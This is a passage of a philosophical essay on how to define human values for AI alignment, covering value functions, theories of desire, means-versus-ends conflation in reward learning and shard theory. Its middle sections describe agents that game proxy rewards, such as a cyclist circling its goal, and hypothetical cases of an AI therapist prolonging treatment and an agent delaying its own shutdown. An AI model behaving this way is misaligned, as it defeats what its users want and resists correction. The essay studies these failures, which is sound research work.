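A machine built on Sotala's definition would first map a person's sources of reward, which might include food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It would use these to help map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each, then use that map to rank possible outcomes. If something new appeared, such as the first aeroplane over a farm, the machine could simulate the farmer's life with aeroplanes, estimate the reward he would get, and work out how he would come to feel about them.

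The last step is risky because how someone would come to feel is not always a guide to what they value now. A machine could make almost any outcome rewarding by altering the person. Sotala saw this risk and proposed that the machine also judge its own actions by the person's existing values. Under this proposal, the machine must not rewrite the person's brain if the person, judging by those values, would not approve.

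Sotala also expected a person's values to contradict one another. His machine would predict how the person would settle a conflict after looking at it from several sides, which is how Haidt describes private moral reasoning. The result might depend on the order in which the person considered things. Sotala thought this gave the machine some freedom to nudge people towards values that were easier to satisfy, as long as their current values allowed it. But a machine that infers this permission from people's feelings, and can also influence those feelings, would need a stricter test of consent than Sotala provides.

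He acknowledged that the framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

### Desire as reward

Timothy Schroeder in 2004, and Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder in 2014, had already defended a similar account of desire, called the reward theory. It holds that to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain organised to treat it as a reward, meaning that the brain uses it in producing the signal from which it learns. In their example, Juan, a beginner, is dancing with a better partner, who smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desired her smile or something it stood for, such as her approval.

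The theory competes with two more familiar ones. The first identifies a desire with a disposition to act. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who turns on every radio he passes, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on. The second theory identifies a desire with a disposition to feel pleasure. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* cites a study of heroin addicts in hospital who pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to earn morphine. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which subjects in a separate study had rated as worthless, but not for salt water. The addicts apparently wanted something that gave them no pleasure.

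The reward theory defines desire by the reward itself, not by the learned estimate of future reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) argues that this is the wrong choice. For example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer remembers adoring a chocolate bar as a boy, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it sickly. The original theory implies that Marge desired frog legs all along and that Homer did not desire the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that Marge wanted a certain taste without knowing that frog legs had it, and that people are often wrong about what they desire. Pober accepts that this answer is coherent, though it isn't what most of us would say about Marge or Homer.

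In Pober's main argument, a desire must be active before someone has the thing they want, because it moves them to get it. The brain registers the reward only when the thing arrives, but the expectation of reward is active beforehand. Pober concludes that a desire is an expectation of reward, computed by the brain's reward system and not by conscious belief.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this, because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that the difference lies in what a person should do when the world doesn't match the belief or desire. If I believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and I wake to clouds, I should give up the belief. If I only want it to be sunny, and I own a machine that controls the weather, I should use the machine. The content is the same in both cases, so a desire can have the content of a prediction.

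The dispute bears on how blameworthy addicts are for acting on their cravings. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that drugs inflate the expectation of reward without changing the reward itself. Much of a craving's force is then not desire, which makes the addict less blameworthy. If Pober is right, the inflated expectation is the desire, so that excuse fails, though others may remain. Both sides take their account of addiction from Berridge and Robinson, who don't describe the relevant brain systems as computing expected and received reward. Pober says he is translating their findings into his own terms.

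Neither theory claims that a person values everything they desire. But Pober's argument helps Sotala in one way, because it explains why a theory of what moves people should be based on the value function instead of reward.

### A mind that evaluates everything

Haas (2023) makes a wider claim that might also seem to support Sotala. In *The Evaluative Mind*, she argues that minds represent facts and reason about them, but also continually rate things as better or worse. She calls this process valuation and says it guides what a person perceives, attends to, remembers and chooses.

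One of Haas's examples is binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different picture in each eye see the two pictures in alternation. When experimenters pair one picture with a reward, people tend to see it first or for longer, and when they pair one with a punishment, the other picture dominates. Haas also predicts that damage to the reward system would impair abilities that depend on valuation. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages that system, do tend to have trouble remembering to carry out plans, although a few studies have found otherwise.

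Haas commits only to the weaker form of the thesis, that valuation is very common in the mind. She also considers two stronger forms. On the first, valuation guides every selection the mind makes, so a single counterexample would refute it. On the second, valuation comes before perception and thought and makes them possible. Haas worries that no evidence could count against the second form, because a determined theorist can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of reward.

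Valuation in this sense is subpersonal, meaning that the brain's machinery does it rather than the person. Haas thinks it very likely plays a part in what people experience as valuing, but she doesn't say that the two are the same. They can't be, if valuation is as common as she argues. When the smoker walks into a room and her eyes go straight to a packet of cigarettes on the table, her brain has rated the packet highly, but that alone doesn't mean she values it. If Haas is right, a restatement needs a principle for picking out the small part of all this rating that counts as the person's values.

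### Agents that learn without a critic

If values are a learned value function, then an agent without one has no values. Such agents seem to exist. A policy-gradient learner stores only a policy. It acts for a while, adds up the reward that followed each action, and makes the actions that did well more likely. The simplest version, called REINFORCE, changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ like this:

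change in θ ∝ sum over all steps t of Rt × ∇ log π(at | st)

The term π(at | st) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step t, and ∇ log π(at | st) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Rt is the total discounted reward from that step onwards, and a larger Rt produces a larger change to θ.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) discusses a learner of this kind that plays rock, paper, scissors. It ends up choosing each move a third of the time. Those fractions specify how to act, but not how good any move is. The critics Hayden and Niv concluded that agents can choose without calculating value. Animals may sometimes learn this way too. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a model that directly learned a policy fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than one that learned values.

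Group-relative methods for training language models also have no critic, so no part of the system learns to predict how well an answer will turn out. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker scores them. Suppose two of four answers are right and score 1, and the other two are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.5, so the right answers are 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Training then makes every word of the right answers somewhat more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely.

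Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient methods need value after all. Such an agent doesn't consult values to act, but it uses them to learn, because Rt is by definition a single-sample estimate of the reward to expect from taking that action in that state. If a chess-playing agent learned only from immediate reward, it would learn to take a pawn even when that loses its queen. This is often not apparent in laboratory tasks, because many of them offer a one-off choice between gambles, where the immediate reward is the only reward. Fox and Loewenstein call the estimates "volatile" because the agent discards them after each episode. They point out that a purely value-based agent doesn't store a policy either but derives one from its estimates when it needs to act, yet nobody describes it as having no policy.

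Likewise, the language model's average score of 0.5 is an estimate of V for that question, the reward that the current policy can expect on it. Good estimates also improve performance. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) updated the critic's value estimates more times per round in a plain policy-gradient learner. The learner then matched or outperformed PPO, a more elaborate and widely used method, on standard control tasks.

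This seems right about learning, but it helps Sotala's account less. An agent computes Rt after receiving the rewards, as a score for what it has already done. Sotala's values are lasting estimates attached to concepts, which a person can consult when thinking about something new. Sripada separates the two roles and observes that even actor-critic systems use value only during learning. After training a language model, developers can discard the critic, if there was one, without changing how the model acts.

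Some researchers already describe trained models as having values. Huang, Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of conversations with its Claude models. They counted as a value any normative consideration that a response stated or demonstrated, so they did not need to look for a value function. A defender of Sotala could say that these are values only in a thin sense, because they describe the model's output and not what produces it.

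The defender could also look for a hidden value function. Developers often penalise a language model during training for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. If the model balances reward against this penalty optimally, an observer can calculate a value function from how much training raised or lowered the probability of each word. But the observer infers this function from the model's choices, as an economist infers a utility function from a shopper's. Sotala rejected utility functions because they leave out whatever produces the choices. By his own standard, researchers would have to find estimates of future reward inside the model and show that they influence what it does. That is possible in principle, since a network could develop such estimates without a part designed to hold them.

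Tan argues that actor-critic programs could have desires, because they treat some things as rewards and learn from them. Learners without a critic do this too. But if a desire is a readiness to produce learning signals, as the reward theory of desire holds, a model loses its desires when its developers stop training it, even though its behaviour doesn't change.

Fox and Loewenstein raise a deeper problem, which concerns people as much as machines. The standard value function exists only under certain assumptions, such as that the agent is indifferent to risk and discounts the future at a constant rate. Suppose a cigarette at 2 p.m. is worth 5 to a smoker, and a smoke-free evening starting five hours later is worth 10. With γ at 0.9 per hour, the evening is worth 5.9 to her at 2 p.m., so she refuses the cigarette. The night before, both values were smaller by the same factor, so she preferred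 the evening then too. A person who discounts this way never changes her mind merely because the cigarette is closer, but real smokers often do. Theorists can define broader notions of value for agents who break the assumptions, but anyone who identifies human values with the brain's value function then has to say which notion they mean.

### Whether the smoker values her cigarettes

Sotala suggests that an addict's wish to quit might consist of a negative feeling about the concept of being a drug user, or a positive one about quitting. Similarly, the smoker would have a bad feeling about being a smoker, a good one about her family, and perhaps a good one about the next cigarette. That describes her conflict better than a single preference would. But the definition still fails the endorsement test, because all of these are feelings about concepts and it doesn't count any of them as more her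 own than the others.

He concedes that the framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. He suggests that separate parts of the mind might pursue short-term and long-term reward, with the short-term part sometimes overpowering the other. This may well be how addiction works, but people don't always endorse their long-term desires or reject their short-term ones. For example, a man can spend twenty years planning a revenge he is ashamed of wanting, and be glad that he once dropped everything to watch an eclipse.

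Sotala's choice of liking over wanting matters more to his account than this division does. It makes his verdict on the smoker differ from those of the two theories of desire, as long as "liking" has its ordinary meaning of enjoyment.

| Account | A cigarette she craves and enjoys | A cigarette she craves but no longer enjoys |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala, values as liking | One of her values | Not one of her values |
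| Arpaly and Schroeder, desire as reward | A desire | A desire much weaker than the craving |
| Pober, desire as expected reward | A desire | A desire as strong as the craving |

Sotala's definition gives the right answer if smoking no longer gives her pleasure. But many smokers enjoy a cigarette after coffee and still wish they didn't smoke, and his definition counts smoking among their values. It can also leave out things people value. Suppose the smoker visits her mother, who has dementia and no longer recognises her, every Sunday. The smoker dreads the visits and enjoys no part of them, yet she would be appalled at the idea of stopping.

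Sotala could say that she has a warm feeling about the idea of looking after her mother, and perhaps she does, but this changes the meaning of "liking". In Berridge's experiments, liking was the pleasure of a taste, which comes with the reward. A value function has to guide people before any reward arrives, so of the two, only the feeling about an idea could serve as one. The experiments that separate liking from wanting do not show that this feeling belongs with liking, and Pober's argument about timing suggests that it may belong with wanting.

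So the preference for liking over wanting doesn't come from the theory of value functions. Sripada, who also treats value as something the brain computes, defines it by its effect on decisions and leaves pleasure out of the definition. In an earlier blog post, written under the name xuenay, Sotala had asked that a model of values explain how they "affect and drive our behavior". Wanting meets that requirement better than liking does, since people can like a thing without doing anything to get it.

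The experiments established that wanting and liking can occur separately, but no measurement of a rat could show which of the two deserves the name "values". Sotala acknowledges that his choice rests on an intuition that the values truly important to us involve liking, whereas wanting without liking is closer to an unwelcome compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin observes that people value things in many different ways and asks more generally which of these an AI system should learn.

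Sotala's intuition is a reasonable answer, and an explication can draw on such intuitions because it has to stay close to the concept it replaces. But the smoker's joyless craving would count as a value under the value function definition, and is excluded only by the everyday concept of values, which distinguishes what people care about from what merely drives them.

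## If values are estimates of future reward, what happens to means and ends?

A man with toothache can keep today's dental appointment or spend the afternoon in the park. If he skips the appointment, he has to wait ten days for another. Suppose the park gives him a reward of 3, each day of toothache gives −1, and the waiting room and the drill together give −2. Without discounting, V is −2 for the waiting room and 3 − 10 − 2 = −9 for the park. The waiting room has the much higher V, so if his brain were well trained, he would go there. But he doesn't value waiting rooms. If a pill could fix the tooth, he would take it and go to the park.

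A value function on its own fails the ends test because it adds the reward from a state itself to the reward expected afterwards, and the total doesn't show how much comes from each. *Reward Learning*, Benjamin Van Roy's 2025 lecture notes, gives the example of a chess player who only wants to win. He assigns a reward of 1 to winning positions, −1 to losing ones and 0 to all others, and cares about the queen only because it helps him win. His value function still gives a high score to almost any position with an extra queen, so someone who read his values off those scores would wrongly conclude that he wants queens for their own sake.

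Treating a means as an end matters to anyone who has to act on another person's values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

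### A halfway point that pays too well

Marklund and colleagues built a world with three states to show that confusing means with ends can do serious harm. A machine that earns reward in the states people find promising may do a task very differently from how a person would.

The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to move to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1, but each attempt has only a small probability ε of succeeding. From the instrumental goal it can move to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M, and then it returns to the common state. The other moves always succeed. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal. The person who set the task wants the highest average reward per step.

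Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends 100 steps on average in the common state, gets a reward of −1, then a reward of 20, and starts again. Its net reward is 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. An agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there gets −1 a step, the worst average possible.

Now suppose a programmer trains the agent on a proxy that matches the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where the programmer has put a reward of 1 as encouragement. Moving on earns the agent 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns it 1 a step, so an agent that maximises the proxy will stay there forever.

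Marklund and colleagues call this kind of mix-up conflation. A proxy r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V* if it is a mixture of the two:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

The degree of conflation is β (beta), which is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't change which policy is best.

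V* is the value function of an agent that acts as well as possible. The task never ends and has no discounting, so V* measures how much more reward the agent will collect from a state than it would at its average rate. From the instrumental goal, the agent gets −1 and then 20 in two steps, compared with 0.37 at its average rate. The value of the instrumental goal is therefore 18.6 above that of the common state, and the value of the terminal goal is 19.8 above it. So, like the dentist's waiting room, the one unpleasant state in this world has almost as high a value as the terminal goal.

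The programmer's encouragement amounts to a β of about 0.10. The table compares the encouragement with the true reward and the value function, with the common state set to 0 in each.

| What the agent maximises | Score at the instrumental goal | Score at the terminal goal | Average per step if it moves on | Average per step if it stays at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
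| Proxy with encouragement | 1 | 20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Value function | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

A machine that followed Sotala's definition literally and maximised a person's value function would be in the last row. His own design is more careful because it also maps the person's sources of reward. This provides the information needed to separate ends from means, but his definition of values doesn't use it.

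The paper's first theorem generalises the example. However small the degree of conflation, β, there are values of M large enough and ε small enough that the best policy for the proxy gets the worst possible true reward. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, the agent gets stuck once β passes about 0.06, but a β of 0.01 does no harm. For a β of 0.01, the proof guarantees failure only when M is above 90,000 and ε is below about 0.003. The programmer's encouragement is also harmless if the agent can leave the common state more easily. Moving on earns more on the proxy than staying if more than one attempt in 19 succeeds, and at one in 15 it earns 1.24 a step.

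Other ways of rewarding intermediate steps are safer. The agent gets stuck because the proxy rewards it for being in a promising state. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward it for progress instead. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it falls back. Staying put earns nothing extra, and over a round trip the gains and losses cancel, so the best policy remains the same. Marklund and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist from 1998 that had no penalty for falling back. It earned reward for getting closer to its goal, and learned to circle the goal indefinitely without arriving.

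### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

A machine can make this mistake even if no programmer adds encouragement by hand. In a common training method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm estimates the rewards that best explain their choices. The usual algorithm assumes that people choose by adding up the rewards within each clip. Suppose one clip shows a robot heading towards treasure and the other shows it wandering away, and both clips end before it could get there. Most people would choose the first because they can see where it leads. The algorithm would then treat being near treasure as rewarding in itself.

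The second theorem makes this exact. It assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the value of the state in which it ends. If each clip lasts one step and both clips in a pair start from the same state, the starting state cancels out and only the values of the two end states affect the choice. The algorithm records those values as rewards. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. This is the last row of the table, and the machine learns it even when people answer every question sensibly.

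By the third theorem, a machine trained like this in the three-state world ends up with the worst possible average. M doesn't have to be large for this to happen, since any value above about 1.01 is enough when ε is 0.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value function instead of the value function alone.

Marklund and Van Roy had already suggested a remedy in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). They showed that a learning algorithm given the more realistic model of how people choose could still infer a person's goals, whatever the person believed about how to reach them. So choices can contain enough information to separate ends from means, as long as the machine learns both a reward function and a value function and keeps them apart. This counts against any definition of values with room for only one of them. But the later paper argues that perfect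 separation may be too difficult in practice, and that a small error can be enough to cause the failure.

### Outside the three-state world

Marklund and colleagues proved their first theorem only for their own example. They expect the same problem wherever the agent can rarely visit the states with high reward and can often visit another state that has high value but low reward. They leave a general proof to future work. They also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*.

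Their best evidence from a trained system comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on rewards learned from people, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. That fits the theory well, since finishing the level ends the game and prevents any further reward, while the top of the ladder is always available.

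The more serious examples are hypothetical. A therapist treating compulsive handwashing may ask a patient to wait a minute before washing, then longer each time. An AI therapist that had learned to treat the first minute as an end could go on asking for one minute forever, particularly as the reward would stop if the patient were cured and left. In another example, a user wants an agent to shut down. If the agent earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. A company would surely notice and correct the therapist's behaviour, but Marklund and colleagues reply that another instrumental goal might then cause the same problem and need its own correction.

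### When a means becomes an end

The obvious way to restore the distinction between means and ends is to say that a person's ends are whatever gives them reward, and that the value function assigns value to the means. That works well enough when someone grinds coffee beans in order to drink the coffee.

It does much worse with the smoker and her daughter. If reward comes only from things like food, warmth and relief from pain, her daughter is valuable to her as a source of hugs, and so as a means, even though the value function makes the waiting room an end. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, objects that theories tying reward to innate signals turn love and science into means, though he also denies that anything has purely terminal value.

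Sotala can avoid both results if some things start out as means and become ends. His definition says that concepts linked to past rewards come to be "valued for their own sake", and people do change in this way. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that money is in itself no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that people first want it for what it buys. But the desire to own money can become stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires it once helped satisfy fade. Mill thought that much the same happens with power, fame and virtue, and that life would be poor if it didn't.

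G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that Mill had "broken down the distinction between means and ends". Mill held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to say that money becomes part of someone's happiness once they want it for itself. Moore asked whether the coins themselves were supposed to be part of a pleasant feeling. That is a good objection to Mill's claim about happiness, but misers can still come to want money for itself, which is all Sotala's argument requires.

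A version of Moore's complaint applies to Sotala. Money can become an end for someone only if it was once just a means. But money had a high value estimate all along, because it led to so many rewards. If anything with a high estimate is a value, the young man saving for a house and the old miser he turns into both value money, and the definition can't describe what changed.

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a study by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats the sugar water together with a chemical that made them sick. When later given a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, the rats still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become rewarding in itself. On his account, the brain had stored an estimate of the cue's value and later used it as a reward when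 deciding what to do. This conflation of estimated value with reward, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a fault in machines, may be an ordinary part of how animals learn. Rigoli suggests that it evolved because it makes decisions simpler.

Rigoli also reports an experiment with a longer chain, in which animals learned that a visual cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the cue. After the food lost its appeal, the animals stopped reacting to the cue but still reacted to the tone. Their reaction to the tone, the signal further from the food, seems to have depended less on the food's appeal. But the experiment measured conditioned reactions, and nobody has checked whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value.

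The rats' lever-pressing could also be a mistake caused by an outdated stored estimate. Animals do stop working for a cue after meeting it many times with no reward, as they would if they were correcting an error. But reactions that have died out sometimes return in a new place or after a delay, so some of the cue's value may survive. Rigoli says researchers have yet to test this for learned rewards.

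With people, we can correct the belief directly and see what they do. Suppose a clerk compiles a weekly report for a department that closed in March. He will stop as soon as someone tells him about the closure. A woman who took up running to lower her blood pressure learns from her doctor, years later, that it has made no difference, and she goes running the next morning as usual. The report was a means for the clerk, while running has become an end for her. Their brains could have held the same estimate for the report and for the run until each learned that the activity wasn't serving its original purpose, and only then would the difference appear.

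People can keep wanting a former means without valuing it. The smoker may have started at 17 to fit in with friends she no longer sees. She knows that smoking no longer serves that purpose, and she wishes she didn't still want to do it. Mill noticed that people can go on doing from habit what they no longer desire for itself, and he thought that habit gave no reason to suppose a thing was good. So a former means seems to become one of someone's values when they still want it after learning that it no longer serves its purpose, and would endorse wanting it. The miser's love of money may meet both conditions. Mill would call it bad if it did more harm than good to the general happiness, but it would still be one of the miser's values.

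An assistant that missed such a change would offer the runner a pill for her blood pressure and expect her to give up running. An assistant that saw such changes where there were none would keep supplying the clerk with paper. It couldn't distinguish the two cases from a value estimate. Rigoli's theory does better because it separates what a person predicts from what has entered their reward function, but it doesn't account for whether the person endorses the result. The theory is also less well supported for the values people talk about most. Rigoli suggests that someone who has learned to enjoy religious services, traditional dress and obeying their parents might infer that what they care about is respecting tradition. He calls this speculative because the experiments have used lights and tones.

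### Values in how a person divides up the possibilities

The accounts so far treat every value as a number attached to something, either a reward or an estimate of reward. In *Locating values in the space of possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues that this leaves some values out. Before a brain can attach a number to an option, it has to divide the possibilities into options. Someone planning tomorrow might ask "work or rest?" or "stay in or go out?", and each question leads them to compare different things. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the set of situations an agent distinguishes its state space, and they usually take it as given.

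Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She sees no point in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still counts her days from sunset. Her feelings, her choices and what she says are all secular. Aronowitz thinks she still values parts of her old life, because those values survive in how she divides up the world. They also affect what she does, since "meat or dairy?" can lead to a different meal from "spicy or not?".

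Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, shows how this works in a single decision. Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he expects to harm them least. He is buying windows, which he divides into single-pane and double-pane. Suppose the shop has equally many of each kind of window, and the number of birds that hit each kind in a year is as follows:

| | Visible coating | Transparent coating | Average |
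|---|---|---|---|
| Single pane | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Double pane | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 9.5 | |

Hamza compares 6 with 5 and orders double-pane windows. The shop sends him a set at random, so he can expect five birds a year to hit it. If he had asked about the coating, he would have compared 1.5 with 9.5 and saved most of those birds. He already knows that coatings matter but doesn't use this when he plans. His estimates are accurate and he wants the right thing, so you couldn't tell what went wrong from his expected values or his rewards.

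If Hamza regularly overlooks the distinctions that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent, because his explicit values favour birds but the values in his state space don't. Most people would probably say he cares about birds but shops badly. I think they would be right if he saw his mistake and changed the order as soon as a friend mentioned coatings. Aronowitz's description would fit better if he kept forgetting after five reminders.

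She considers a simpler explanation, that a state space only reflects values located elsewhere. A robot designed to trim a hedge maze has to represent the height of the hedges, while one designed to find the exit needs only a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's job from the distinctions it draws, but those distinctions add nothing to its goals, because the designer chose the goals first and derived the distinctions from them.

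Aronowitz argues that people, by contrast, get their state spaces partly from language, culture and personal history, not only from their current rewards. Her evidence includes a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. She concludes that the way people divide up possibilities is part of what they value.

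The conclusion goes further than the experiments. A French speaker who sees a new event when someone turns towards the stairs doesn't value turning as a result. Aronowitz also says she knows of no study testing whether a person's past values survive in their present state space, as Masha's case requires. Her other argument, which she takes from Jeffrey Seidman, seems stronger. Caring about someone partly involves attending to them, and attention depends on drawing the right distinctions. A father who could list his son's allergies but never thought of them while cooking would fail to care about him in one important way, however warmly he felt.

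The same reasoning applies to the smoker, who divides her day into the stretches between cigarettes and sees a train journey as two hours without one. If how a person divides things up is part of what they value, this counts towards her valuing cigarettes, even though she would be glad to see her day differently. Aronowitz could call her ambivalent too, but that would put the craving back among her values, which the endorsement test was meant to prevent.

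Even if people's state spaces only give clues to what they value, a machine that ignores those state spaces will get their values wrong. Van Roy lists this among the unsolved problems of reward learning. A person may track a situation using different states from the machine's, so the machine has to discover those states as well as the rewards attached to them. If the machine's states recorded the price and calories of every lunch but not whether it contained meat or milk, no amount of reward data would let it represent the question Masha asks.

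## Are values shards, influences on decisions that switch on in certain contexts?

Asking "meat or dairy?" changes what Masha eats for lunch, although she no longer sees any point in the rule behind the question. In shard theory, values consist entirely of influences on decisions. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed the theory in an online essay in September 2022, hold that past rewards strengthened these influences and that they switch on in particular contexts.

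The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives an example in its summary of *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Someone's reward circuits fire when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, these thoughts make up a friendship shard, which affects what the person does when the friend is around or comes to mind.

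### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, they assume that the local wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, so genes can't build in a concept such as "juice" or "friend". Second, they assume that the brain builds its world model by constantly predicting what it will experience next and correcting its mistakes. Third, they assume that the brain learns by reinforcement, with inborn circuits producing rewards and the thoughts and decisions that led to a reward becoming more likely in similar situations.

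Their main example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose her genes supply a circuit that produces a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She grabs a pouch that happens to be in front of her and takes a sip. The reward makes her more likely to reach for a pouch whenever she sees one straight ahead. At this stage she has only a reflex. If the pouch is behind her, she does nothing, because she has no representation of things she can't see.

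As her predictions improve, she comes to represent the juice as being behind her. Eventually she happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex, and she gets the juice. The reward now also strengthens turning round when she thinks of juice behind her. With repetition, the concept of juice in her world model becomes linked to a growing collection of responses, which Pope and Turner call a juice shard.

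Planning develops in the same way, because a baby who can predict that a movement will bring a pouch into view gets more juice by acting on the prediction. By then she has other shards too, such as one for playing with adults. If she turned towards the juice, then towards her father, then back again, she would get neither, so her brain has to learn to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner say the juice shard "bids" for a plan when its activity makes the brain more likely to adopt that plan, for example by bringing a memory of juice to mind at the right moment. They don't say how the brain adds up the bids.

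The smoker's cigarettes would have produced a shard in the same way, through thousands of small rewards after meals and at bus stops. When she leaves dinner halfway through her daughter's story to smoke, her family shard and her smoking shard are both active, but the smoking shard influences her decision more. An hour later, with the craving gone, the family shard may easily outweigh it.

### Why the juice shard bids for juice

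Although reward created the baby's shard, the shard makes her favor plans that end with her drinking juice rather than plans that end in reward. When she got the juice, she was responding to a pouch, not thinking about her own reward circuits.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that the same holds for reinforcement learning in general. In Turner's example, you get pizza with friends after work, and the taste produces a reward. Your brain traces the reward back to thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and makes them more likely next time. If you had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", you would have become a little more interested in reward for its own sake. But learning from reward doesn't require you to think about reward. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something an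 agent must want. In REINFORCE, for example, reward only scales the updates to the policy.

Many researchers had assumed otherwise, partly because mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replies that if such proofs applied to people, your learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. If a drug on the other side of the world produced an enormous reward, value iteration, one of these algorithms, would eventually send an agent to get it. The algorithm repeatedly passes estimates of future reward back from each state to the states that lead to it, until the drug's reward raises the estimates for states near the agent. A person, however, learns only from what happens to them, and can avoid the drug because they know what it would do.

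Another common argument was that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but the animals it produced don't care about that above all else. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours wanting red objects as much as wanting reward.

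Turner later narrowed the argument twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the claim that policy-gradient training always strengthens the computations that came before a reward. Such training makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which is a weaker claim. In 2023 he added that the essay was about policy-gradient learners without a world model. People do have world models, and if they also plan by comparing predicted rewards, as some theories of the brain suppose, then their planning aims at predicted reward. The argument therefore applies to people only if human planning works more like bidding.

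If it does, shard theory handles the world test well. The smoker's family shard grew from rewards that came while she was thinking about her daughter, so it is attached to the concept of her daughter in her world model. When she imagines taking the drug that would permanently convince her that her family was thriving, her world model predicts a neglected child and a contented mother, and the shard weighs against taking it. Turner gives the same explanation of why most people don't want to wirehead, that is, to stimulate their own reward signal directly instead of obtaining what normally causes it.

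He adds a complication in a footnote. He thinks most people, if offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. So people care partly about their own experiences, which the world test allows. The smoker could choose the pleasure over the pizza and still refuse the drug.

### A network that looked for cheese

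Turner and his collaborators then looked for evidence in a trained network. In the first post of their series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023), they invited predictions before publishing their results. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained the network to find cheese in computer-generated mazes. It received a reward of 10 whenever it reached the cheese, which during training was always within the five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner.

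Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, moved the cheese elsewhere. The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, and used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, to predict where the agent would go. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

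The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path. This fits the idea of a shard that switches on when cheese is nearby, even behind a wall. But a single score that combined closeness to the cheese with closeness to the corner could produce similar choices, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that the agent had two shards.

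Mini and colleagues therefore looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. They inspected the grids and found 11 channels whose activations were high around the cheese. They then changed activations while the network was running, without retraining it. In one method, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those recorded from the same channels in another maze. In another, they subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner.

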